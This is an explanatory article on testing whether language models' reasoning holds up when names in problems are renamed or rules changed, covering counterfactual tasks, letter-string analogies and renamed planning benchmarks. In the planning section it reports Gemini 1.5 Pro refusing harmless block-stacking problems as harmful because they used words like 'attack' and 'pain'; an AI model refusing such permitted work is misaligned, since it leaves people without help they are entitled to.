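# Does AI reasoning survive when the names in a problem are changed or removed?

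## What does renaming change in a problem, and what does it leave alone?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. It processes text in chunks called tokens, which can be whole common words, pieces of rarer words, or sometimes single characters. Models often do better on hard problems when they write out their working before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

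In training text, names and structure appear together. Python programs use the word `len` where they need the length of a list, and articles about the drug warfarin mention bleeding. A model that gets a problem right may therefore have followed the relations in the problem or relied on what usually accompanies those names, and the right answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers therefore pose the same problem twice, with different names the second time, and compare the scores. The comparison also matters in practice because someone who wanted help with harmful work could hide its subject by changing the names. The concern is then uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with a model, compared with the best help available without it.

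### One puzzle, edited four ways

A puzzle about three people's heights is enough to show the edits that researchers make.

| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl. Who is tallest? | Anna |
| Renaming, meaningless names | Qev is taller than Dorp. Dorp is taller than Zim. Who is tallest? | Qev |
| Renaming, misleading names | Tiny is taller than Stretch. Stretch is taller than Giant. Who is tallest? | Tiny |
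| Abstraction | A woman is taller than a man. A man is taller than another man. Who is tallest? | None follows |
| Counterfactual task | Here "taller than" means "shorter than". Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl. Who is tallest? | Carl |

Renaming replaces each name in a problem with another, one for one, so the structure and the correct solution stay the same. The new names may be meaningless, such as nonsense words or random strings, or misleading, with ordinary meanings that conflict with their roles in the problem.

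Abstraction replaces a specific thing with a category or a variable. Using variables just renames the people in the puzzle, which can still be solved (x is taller than y, y is taller than z). Using categories makes it unsolvable, because once Ben and Carl have both become "a man", nobody can tell whether the man in the first sentence is one of the men in the second.

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with changed rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function from inputs to outputs under a "world", meaning the conditions that hold while the solver works. Ordinary addition assumes base 10. In base 9, where 8 is the highest digit, 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89, but the solver still adds column by column and carries.

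Misleading names and counterfactual rules can be hard to tell apart. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models small programs and the formal rules for running them. One variant swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracts. Another replaces the operators with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models rarely encounter. If a tester changes what + means but not the program, the correct output changes and the task is counterfactual. If the tester also rewrites the program to match, the correct output stays the same and the edit is a renaming with misleading names.

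### What an ideal solver would do

For renaming it is possible to write down what a perfect solver would do. Let x be a problem, s a one-to-one renaming and f a solver. Then

f(s(x)) = s(f(x))

Renaming a problem and then solving it gives the same result as solving it and then renaming the answer: f(s(x)) = s(f(x)), where s renames and f solves. In the height puzzle, f(x) is Anna and s turns Anna into Qev, so a solver given the puzzle about Qev, Dorp and Zim should answer Qev. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) defines it for computer programs, where s can be any permutation of the names a program may use. If the answer contains no names, as when it is a number, s leaves it unchanged and the condition becomes f(s(x)) = f(x), which is invariance in the strict sense.

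A renaming is allowed to change only some of the words in a problem. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) divide a vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, which a renaming may permute, and tokens with fixed identities. The names Anna, Ben and Carl are interchangeable, but "taller" is fixed, and replacing it without defining the new word would remove part of the problem.

A program that uses only a problem's structure is guaranteed to handle the problem the same way after renaming. For classical planning programs, for example, a domain with scrambled names is essentially identical to the original, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). An ordinary language model has no such guarantee. It stores a separate learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, so "Anna" and "Qev" enter the computation as different numbers. Any consistency in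 how the model treats them has to come from training.

Işık and Li built a network that is guaranteed to treat a problem the same way when its interchangeable symbols are renamed. It runs a parallel stream of computation for each of these symbols, giving that symbol its own embedding and the other interchangeable symbols a shared placeholder. The streams use the same weights and exchange information through an average. Renaming the symbols only reorders the streams, which does not affect the average.

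Işık and Li also measure how close a model comes to the ideal. A tester gives the model n renamed versions of one problem, undoes the renaming in each answer, and counts the distinct answers, u. The score is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1). With ten versions, one distinct answer gives a score of 1, four give 0.67, and ten give 0. A model that makes the same mistake on all ten versions also scores 1, so a high score is evidence of consistency but not of correctness.

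### Closed tasks and knowledge-dependent tasks

The formula assumes that s applies to every name on which the answer depends. This assumption can fail in Python, where `len` is defined outside the programs that use it. If a tester renames `len` inside one of these programs and changes nothing else, the program breaks. Miceli-Barone and colleagues avoided this by starting each program with a statement that swaps the functions themselves.

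A problem in words can depend on outside definitions in the same way. For example, the question of whether a patient on warfarin can safely add aspirin does not mention that both drugs raise the risk of bleeding. If warfarin is renamed Qev, the solver can no longer apply any knowledge of warfarin to the question.

A closed task is one whose statement contains every fact and rule that a solver needs. A knowledge-dependent task also requires facts that the solver must recall, usually from a name. Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) built *KOR-Bench* around nearly this distinction. They wrote 125 rules for invented arithmetic operators, ciphers, puzzles and the like, altered them so that they should not appear in common training data, and attached ten questions to each. They argue that recall and reasoning are harder to separate on tests such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GPQA (difficult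 science questions). The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because even a closed task requires English and often some arithmetic, and Ma and colleagues let background knowledge help the solver as long as the stated rules determine the answer.

On a closed task, where the problem contains all the information needed to solve it, changing the names wouldn't affect an ideal solver's score. If a model's score drops, either the model depended on the names or something else went wrong in the test. On a task that requires outside knowledge, even an ideal solver would score lower. A pharmacologist asked about aspirin and "Qev", an invented name for a real drug, could only guess, but that wouldn't show that she can't reason. On these tasks, the drop in score measures how much the answer depended on knowing what the name refers to.

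Names can affect performance on a closed task, even though the task requires no outside knowledge. If all mammals can fly and whales are mammals, then whales can fly. A solver that rejects this inference because real whales cannot fly has judged the content instead of the logic. Psychologists and AI researchers call it a content effect when the believability or familiarity of the content changes the accuracy of a logical judgement. Wu and colleagues found this effect in every model they tested on a set of logic problems. The models were right more often when more of the premises were true.

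A model may also undo the renaming through re-identification, which means working out from structure alone what the problem is really about. For example, if a rule says that x is the Qev of z whenever x is the Dorp of y and y is the Dorp of z, a model may infer that Qev means grandparent and Dorp means parent. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) tested something close to this by giving models logical rules with some of the relation names missing. On rules about a family, OpenAI's GPT models and Command R+ named every missing relation correctly, while Llama got two right. Where re-identification is possible, a high score on the renamed version does not prove that the model solved the problem without using what it knows about the original subject.

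### Retention, and what guessing does to it

Retention is the score on the renamed version divided by the score on the original. If a model scored 90% on a four-option test and 60% after renaming, its retention would be 67%. That figure is too high, because renaming can't remove the points that guessing earns on both versions. The usual correction, which *MuseBench* (2026) applies to multiple-choice questions about audiovisual art, turns a score p into (p − c)/(1 − c), where c is the score that pure guessing would earn. With four options c is 25%, so 90% becomes 0.867, 60% becomes 0.467, and retention drops to 54%. On a yes-or-no test, where c is 50%, the same two scores would give a retention of only 25%. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, a score of 0.5 is likewise respectable where guessing earns 0.25 but worthless where guessing earns 0.5. The correction assumes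 that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among the options, which real models may not do.

Small samples can also mislead. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark in which models look for logical formulas that fit small structures, includes a renaming trial on 30 problems. Gemini 3 fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, a retention of 83%, and GPT-5.2 rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a retention of 110%. Each change amounts to only two problems, and a single score on 30 problems has a standard error of almost nine percentage points. The trial is good evidence that renaming doesn't make these models' scores collapse, but it is too small to measure finer differences reliably.

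### Other reasons for a lower score

If a model's corrected retention on a closed task really is 54%, weak reasoning is one possible explanation, but a tester has to rule out several others before accepting it.

Nearly every meaningless name splits into awkward tokens. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), English text averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings 1.9, so a random name takes more tokens than an English one of the same length. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of spelling mistakes that break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. With a typing error in one word out of ten, Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 84.5% to 70.6%. Transposed letters lowered it to 56.9%, while fillers such as "um" left it at 84.0%. Averaged over four tests, typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3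 points in its standard mode and by more, 14.7 points, in its reasoning mode.

It is less certain that the fragments themselves cause the harm. When Zhu and colleagues held the number of tokens equal for one small model, it scored two points lower with typing errors than with harmless padding, but two points higher with transposed letters, so their case rests more on a regression over 4,160 examples. Typing errors also differ from clean renaming because the model has to recover the intended word, and a name like Qev has none. In some tasks random strings even help. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) had models count the items in lists. Random strings took about four times as many tokens as the comparison items, yet every model counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Counting is very different from solving a logic problem, but the result shows that a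 tester cannot assume the direction of the effect and has to run a control. Thimmaiah and colleagues ran one because their unfamiliar symbols had raised the median length of the human-written programs from 81 tokens to 142.

Sometimes the edit damages the problem. Abstraction can delete information needed to solve it, as it did with the two men in the height puzzle, and a model is not at fault for failing a problem that has no answer. Careless renaming can also garble the wording. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) records a problem in which an automatic replacement changed the variable *a* to "coefalpha" and also replaced the English article "a", producing the phrase "coefalpha randomly chosen point". A tester can catch both faults by having a person or a program solve the edited version.

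Failure on a counterfactual task can have more than one explanation. The model may have missed the new rule altogether. Wu and colleagues check for this with an easier question under the same rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). The new version may also be harder for anyone, since base 11, for example, has an extra digit. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

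Long random names also make a model reach its output limit sooner, because the working repeats them at every step. Reasoning models write a great deal, and testers often cap the number of tokens. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Phi-4-reasoning, which used about 6,000 tokens per answer on average, fell from 72% to 53% under a cap of 1,024. Unfinished working can be worse than none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2, on half its token budget, scored 17% with truncated working and 53% with no written working.

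Researchers disagree about how many failures output limits explain. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models' accuracy fell to nearly zero once puzzles passed a certain complexity. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, takes 2^N − 1 moves for N discs, which at roughly ten tokens a move is more than 300,000 tokens for 15 discs. It added that models often cut the list of moves short and give its length as the reason. But it also acknowledged that most models failed well before they reached the output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) split large puzzles into smaller ones and still found failures that output length could not explain. Output limits probably explain part of the drop in accuracy, so a renaming test that ignores them will overstate the effect of the names.

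### When the original score is too high

Retention also falls when something has inflated the score on the original version. The most commonly suspected cause is contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts exact copies, restatements with the same meaning, and other problems from the same source as contamination. Exact copies are common. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that 27.7% of the MMLU entries it checked were contaminated by text in DCLM-baseline, a large web collection.

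*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the size of the effect by contaminating a model on purpose. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on about 13,700 examples that included three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the contaminated copy averaged 53.3%. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the clean copy scored 21.7% and the contaminated copy 40.0%.

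Suppose a model can solve 45 out of 100 problems under any names and has memorised the answers to another 15 in their original wording. Renaming lowers its score from 60% to 45%, so its retention is 75%, even though its reasoning doesn't depend on the names. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models and found that contamination raised their scores fairly evenly, so their order seldom changed. That should reassure anyone choosing between models, but contamination still distorts retention, which depends on the absolute score.

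The error can also go in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues caution that nobody can be sure how rare a given counterfactual condition is in training data. If a model's training data included many base-9 sums, its score on them will overstate how well it handles a new rule.

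## Do models cope when the familiar rules of a task are changed?

Changing a rule makes a problem harder than changing its names does. If only the names change, the original procedure still works, and the solver just has to apply it to new words. But a rule change makes that procedure give a wrong answer, so the solver has to avoid it at every step, even though the problem looks just like thousands of others that the procedure solves.

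In base 10, the earlier example 27 + 62 equals 89, with no carrying. A solver that adds by habit as if in base 10 also answers 89 in base 9, but that isn't a possible base-9 number because base 9 has no digit 9. The correct answer is 100. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes one group of nine with nothing left over, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so the solver writes another 0 and carries another 1. Converting to base 10 confirms the answer, since 27 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and 25 + 56 = 81, which is 9 × 9 and therefore 100 in base 9.

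### Eleven tasks from 2023

Wu and colleagues shaped later work on this question with a 2023 study. They gave four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2) eleven tasks, each under its usual rule and under a changed one. In two of the tasks, the changed rule was that Python numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. The table shows GPT-4's scores on the other nine when prompted to think step by step, with one changed version per task. The last column shows its scores on the comprehension check, an easier question under the new rule, such as where the knights and bishops start in chess.

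| Task | What changed | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Verb comes last | 76.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing three objects by compass direction | Compass turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
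| Drawing an object by writing code | Object upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| Fingering guitar chords | Lowest string tuned down to D | 42.5% | 25.8% | 100% |
| Naming the nth note of a famous tune | Tune in another key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for one attribute inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

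GPT-4 passed nearly all the checks, so it could usually state the new rule or apply it to something easy, but it failed to apply the rule correctly throughout a longer problem. In the most extreme case, the compass task, GPT-4 gave the new directions correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of problems. In the chess task, half of the openings were legal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4's retention from 61% to about 10%.

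The logic score may overstate the ability to reason from changed premises. Wu and colleagues changed the premises by swapping words, so a set of statements about dogs might become one about headphones. A model could swap the words back, solve the familiar version and translate the answer. The other three models all scored below 10% in base 9, but those scores may understate their reasoning ability. Claude passed the base-9 check only 47.5% of the time and PaLM-2 only 53.5%, so they may not have understood what base 9 was.

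Practice with a rule seems to have mattered more than its closeness to the usual one. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. Without step-by-step working, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11.

The drawings show more directly how familiar patterns can interfere with a new rule. Some objects, such as houses, have a usual way up. When the prompt asked for these turned by 90 degrees, GPT-4's success rate fell from 93.1% to 21.3%. For objects with no usual way up, it fell only from 76.2% to 69.8%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since the judges could mark an orientation wrong only where there was a right one. But Wu and colleagues also show houses and penguins that GPT-4 left upright even though it had passed the check.

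### Reasoning and reciting together

Wu and colleagues argue that models both reason and recite, although their title presents these as alternatives. Their main evidence is that scores under the usual and changed rules tend to rise and fall together. Models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the changed version too, and GPT-4 mostly did better on the easier problems within a task under both sets of rules. When the numbers being added grew from two digits to four, its score fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. They take the shared pattern as a sign that the models used some of the same skill under both sets of rules, and the much slower fall in base 10 as a sign of memory, because a memorized answer does not become harder to produce when the sum gets longer.

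The shared pattern is fairly weak evidence on its own, since long sums are harder by any method, even two unrelated ones. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wu and colleagues put solved examples into the prompt. With sixteen examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and the gap to base 10 shrank from about 60 points to under 12. A model that could only recite base-10 sums would not have improved like that. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the remaining gap, because the gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example.

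The pattern had exceptions. On the compass task, PaLM-2 scored 84% under the usual rule, below GPT-4, but 91% with the compass turned by 180 degrees, where GPT-4 scored 9%. Differences in training data may explain this. Another possible explanation, which Wu and colleagues take from work on tasks where larger models do worse, is that larger models rely more on what is likely in their training text, which makes it harder for them to follow a changed rule.

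The researchers did not test people, but they supposed that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if rushed, and would recover if they had time to revise.

### The dispute over letter strings

Both people and models have been tested on a smaller puzzle, the letter-string analogy, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study how people make analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better overall, with odds of a correct answer about 1.8 times the students'. Webb and his colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without direct training.

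The critics suspected that GPT-3 had been trained on such puzzles from the web. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, kept the puzzles but shuffled the alphabet. Their prompt included the new order, which begins x y l k w b f z t and later runs j r q a h v g m. Suppose q a h v changes to q a h m, and the puzzle is to change k w b f in the same way. In the new order, m is two places after v, so the last letter moves two places, from f to t, and the answer is k w b t. The ordinary alphabet gives no answer, because m is nine places before v and there is no letter nine places before f. All 121 students in the study solved puzzles in both alphabets, and their accuracy stayed high. GPT-3 scored below 10% on most types of puzzle that required it to find a new letter, but did much better when it only had to delete or rearrange letters already in the puzzle.

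Shuffling the alphabet can count as renaming with misleading names, since replacing a with x, b with y and so on turns an ordinary puzzle into a shuffled one. It also works like a rule change for the solver, because the familiar alphabetical order now gives wrong answers.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 participants. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven alphabets for each number, and also made up alphabets of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People's scores hardly changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' fell. The gap between people and GPT-4 was smaller on the hardest puzzles, where people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%. In 2025, *Analogical Reasoning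 Inside Large Language Models* reported the same decline in Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, whose accuracy fell as the alphabet departed further from the usual one.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered a different explanation. Solving a shuffled puzzle requires working out how far apart two letters are in a list, and language models were bad at counting. GPT-4 correctly identified the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, and it solved 21.7% of the puzzles unaided. A version that could write and run code solved them about as often as people did, and it used the code only to look up the letters' positions. When that version was told not to use code, its score fell to 22.5%. Writing out its working without code helped GPT-4 a little, but it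 still scored well below people.

Contamination does not explain the improvement. In the 2024 preprint of the same title by Webb, Holyoak and Lu, the version with code did equally well on a second, newly made shuffled alphabet. But on one type of puzzle with letters two places apart, it got nine out of ten wrong because it did not run code to check the interval and treated the letters as neighbours.

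This is good evidence that trouble finding letters' positions caused most of GPT-4's errors, but it doesn't show that the critics were wrong about what GPT-4 could do unaided. Writing code to turn letters into numbers converts the strange puzzle into a familiar one. Webb and colleagues accept this, but reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them as old ones.

The study by Lewis and Mitchell also used a second puzzle, a three-by-three grid of digits with one missing. Renaming the digits as symbols barely changed GPT-4's score, which was 81.0% with digits and 79.2% with symbols. Moving the gap from its conventional place in the last cell to a random cell lowered GPT-4's score to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly from 71.5% to 77.1%. The symbol grids left out puzzles in which the digits go up or down, because symbols have no natural order. This omission matters because in the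 letter-string puzzles, where order is essential, symbols hurt the models even more than shuffled letters did, although there were only 40 of the simplest symbol puzzles. Symbols have no practised order for a model to suppress, so suppressing a familiar order can't be the whole difficulty. Reading positions off an unfamiliar list must be part of it.

A model can do poorly on analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet even when it can find positions in that alphabet, so counting doesn't explain everything either. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) compared 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine and four models on simple letter-string analogies. Adults scored 88% with the Latin alphabet, 91% with the Greek and 89% with a list of symbols. The children scored 62%, 66% and 67%. GPT-4o scored 85% with the Latin alphabet,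 close to the adults, but only 63% with the Greek and 48% with the symbols, below the children on both. Claude 3.5 fell from 68% to 62% to 46%, yet it did well in all three alphabets when asked directly which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another.

Stevenson and colleagues capped each answer at ten tokens, and Lewis and Mitchell chose not to test reasoning models or have models write out their working. Their results therefore show what models could do in 2023 and 2024 when they had to answer at once.

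### What current models can do

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi tested five recent models on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles from the reply by Webb and colleagues. Each model attempted 600 puzzles with letters one place apart and 600 with letters two places apart.

| Model | One place apart | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
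| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In the earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the second kind, and four of the five models, all but GLM-5.3, beat them. Long and colleagues did not test the models on the ordinary alphabet, but GPT-5.4 scored so high that its retention must be at least 97%. For that model, the gap on these puzzles has closed. GPT-5.4 did worse with less reasoning, solving 89.3% of the first kind at its low-effort setting. This fits the counting explanation, because a model with space to write out long working can go through a list one letter at a time.

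The weaker models may be better than their scores suggest. They mostly did worst on puzzles with one wrong letter to repair. With letters two places apart, Kimi-K3 scored 48% on these puzzles, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each puzzle, but some puzzles allow another sensible rule. For example, x k l y w might become x y l k w by sorting the letters or by swapping the second and fourth. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. When Webb and colleagues read GPT-4's answers to ten of the repair puzzles by hand, they counted all ten as errors, but every one followed a valid alternative rule. Some of the answers marked wrong in 2026 could have done the same.

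GPT-5.4's score could also overstate its ability, because the puzzles have been public since 2023 and all use one alphabet. We also can't infer from this score how well it would do at base-9 sums or altered chess. The figures from Wu and colleagues for those tasks are for models from early 2023.

Small models still had serious trouble with changed rules in late 2025. *Rethinking RL Evaluation (2025)* tested two models after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. On problems whose rules contradicted known facts, the score of the model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and that of the model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In their written working, the models went back to memorised facts instead of applying the rule in the prompt. This is the clearest sign of a failure to suppress old knowledge,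 though models this small are a poor guide to how the largest ones behave.

Larger models struggle when they have to discover the changed rule themselves. *SciGame (2026)* tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on working out scientific laws from observations. Given four preset observations, the models succeeded on average in 58.6% of attempts at one set of real laws, which the benchmark labels historical, but in none after those laws were altered. On a second set, altering the laws lowered the average from 21.3% to 8.9%.

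*SciGame* suggests that familiar laws keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. A simpler explanation is that four observations may be too few to determine the form of an altered law. With a real law, a model can fill gaps in the observations from memory, so the original task partly tests knowledge, and even an ideal solver might score lower on the altered version. Letting models choose their own observations partly tests this explanation. On the second set of altered laws, doing so raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 9.7% to 16.7%, but GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. Choosing observations helped only the model that could pick useful ones, and even GPT-6 Astra still failed five times out of six.

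Open-ended questions about imaginary changes are harder to score. *The Illusion of What If (2026)* asked models to trace the long-run consequences of a hypothetical premise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but both were far from perfect. A good answer requires both extensive knowledge of how the real world works and consistent use of the premise, so a poor answer may come from a failure in either.

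## Can models plan when every action and object has a meaningless name?

Planning problems suit a renaming test because each problem states everything needed to solve it and a program can check the answers. A planning problem lists objects, a starting state, a goal and the available actions. The solver has to find a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

The state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Suppose an action has preconditions P, makes the facts A true and makes the facts D false. It can happen in state S only if S contains everything in P, and it then changes the state to

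(S − D) ∪ A

which is the old state with D taken out and A put in. A plan is valid if every action can happen when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

Checking a plan therefore only requires comparing sets of facts. A one-to-one renaming doesn't affect which sets contain which others, so a plan is valid under the old names exactly when its translation is valid under the new ones. Retention also needs little correction for guessing, because a random sequence of actions rarely reaches the goal.

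Much of the research uses Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or unstack one from another. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. For *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University wrote these rules in three vocabularies. Here is the action of picking up a block x in each vocabulary.

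| | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up x | attack x | 1jpkithdyjmlikck x |
| Must be true first | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty | province x; planet x; harmony | aqcjuuehivl8auwt x; 51nbwlachmfartjn x; 3covmuy4yrjthijd |
| Becomes true | the hand holds x | pain x | gk5asm3f7u1fekpj x |
| Becomes false | all three preconditions | all three preconditions | all three preconditions |

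### Early failures

Planning researchers disguised names long before language models existed. In 1998 Drew McDermott added renamed problems to the International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs worked on any subject. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* describes his Mystery domain as a disguised problem about moving cargo in vehicles with limited fuel. Valmeekam and his colleagues disguised Blocksworld in the same way and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. It is now part of *PlanBench* (2022), a common set of planning tests for language models.

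In 2023 GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems. It solved one of the 600 when the actions and objects had misleading names, and none when the names were random strings. Adding a solved example to the prompt raised these scores only to 26 with misleading names and 12 with random strings. When the example also described the state before and after each action, GPT-4 solved 54 of the problems with misleading names. Of 50 people given an ordinary problem, 39 solved it. They weren't given a renamed version, so the study didn't measure how much renaming would hurt people's performance.

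GPT-4 solved one block-stacking problem with ordinary names, using two unnecessary actions, but failed the same problem with misleading names. A red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan takes four actions: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, stack it on red. With misleading names, GPT-4 first moved the red block to the table, which was legal but unnecessary. It then tried to "attack" the yellow block. "Attack" meant picking up a block from the table, but the yellow block was still on the orange one. GPT-4's first four actions were in the same order as in the shortest plan, but it applied them to the wrong blocks. It could have copied that order from the solved example in the prompt, which used the same four actions.

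Feedback helped GPT-4 much less after renaming. The researchers took 50 problems that it had failed in each version and gave it feedback from a checking program on what was wrong with each attempt, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of the ordinary problems but only five of those with misleading names. The researchers concluded that its success on ordinary problems probably came from matching patterns, since reasoning should still work when the names change.

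Stronger models did not immediately do better on the renamed problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, solved 376 of the 600 ordinary problems but only five with misleading names. No standard model reached 5% on the problems with misleading names. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer at all on the grounds that doing so would be harmful, perhaps because the problems contained words such as "attack" and "pain".

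OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, brought the first large improvement. It solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. On 200 problems about delivering packages, its score fell from 94% with ordinary names to 52% with random strings. It wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable Blocksworld problems impossible when the names were random strings, but none when they were ordinary. The random-string problems also used a more formal prompt, so the names alone may not explain the difference between 52.8% and 37.3%.

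### 360 new problems

The *PlanBench* Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and plans that could run to more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, or 360 in total. Besides Blocksworld, the domains are:

- Childsnack: making and serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies
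- Floortile: painting floor tiles in a pattern with robots
- Miconic: taking passengers to their floors in a lift
- Rovers: collecting samples and images with planetary rovers
- Sokoban: pushing boxes to set places on a grid
- Spanner: collecting spanners to tighten nuts
- Transport: delivering packages

For the renamed version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, object and type of fact with a random string. Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not use tools. The prompt included the full rules, solved examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. A validation program checked every plan. The researchers also gave three classical planners 30 minutes for each problem. These programs search systematically for a plan, and renaming doesn't affect them. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the 2023 planning competition.

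| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 100% |

When the names were random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only three fewer problems than the best classical planner. A model that depended on the names' ordinary meanings could not have done that. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so language models can probably do better than these scores.

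Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems after the renaming, but some of that loss may be due to chance. If its attempts at the two versions were independent, the difference between the totals would have a standard error of about 13 problems, though the real uncertainty is probably smaller because the underlying problems were the same. Some scores rose after renaming, which also suggests considerable chance variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved 31 Spanner problems with ordinary names and 41 with random strings. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 53 and 64 fewer problems after the renaming, and those losses are too large to explain by chance.

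Planning skill and retention did not always improve together. Gemini 3 Pro solved 72 more problems with ordinary names than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it also did better with meaningless names. But its retention was about the same, so it was not noticeably less dependent on familiar names.

### Did the model recognise the problems?

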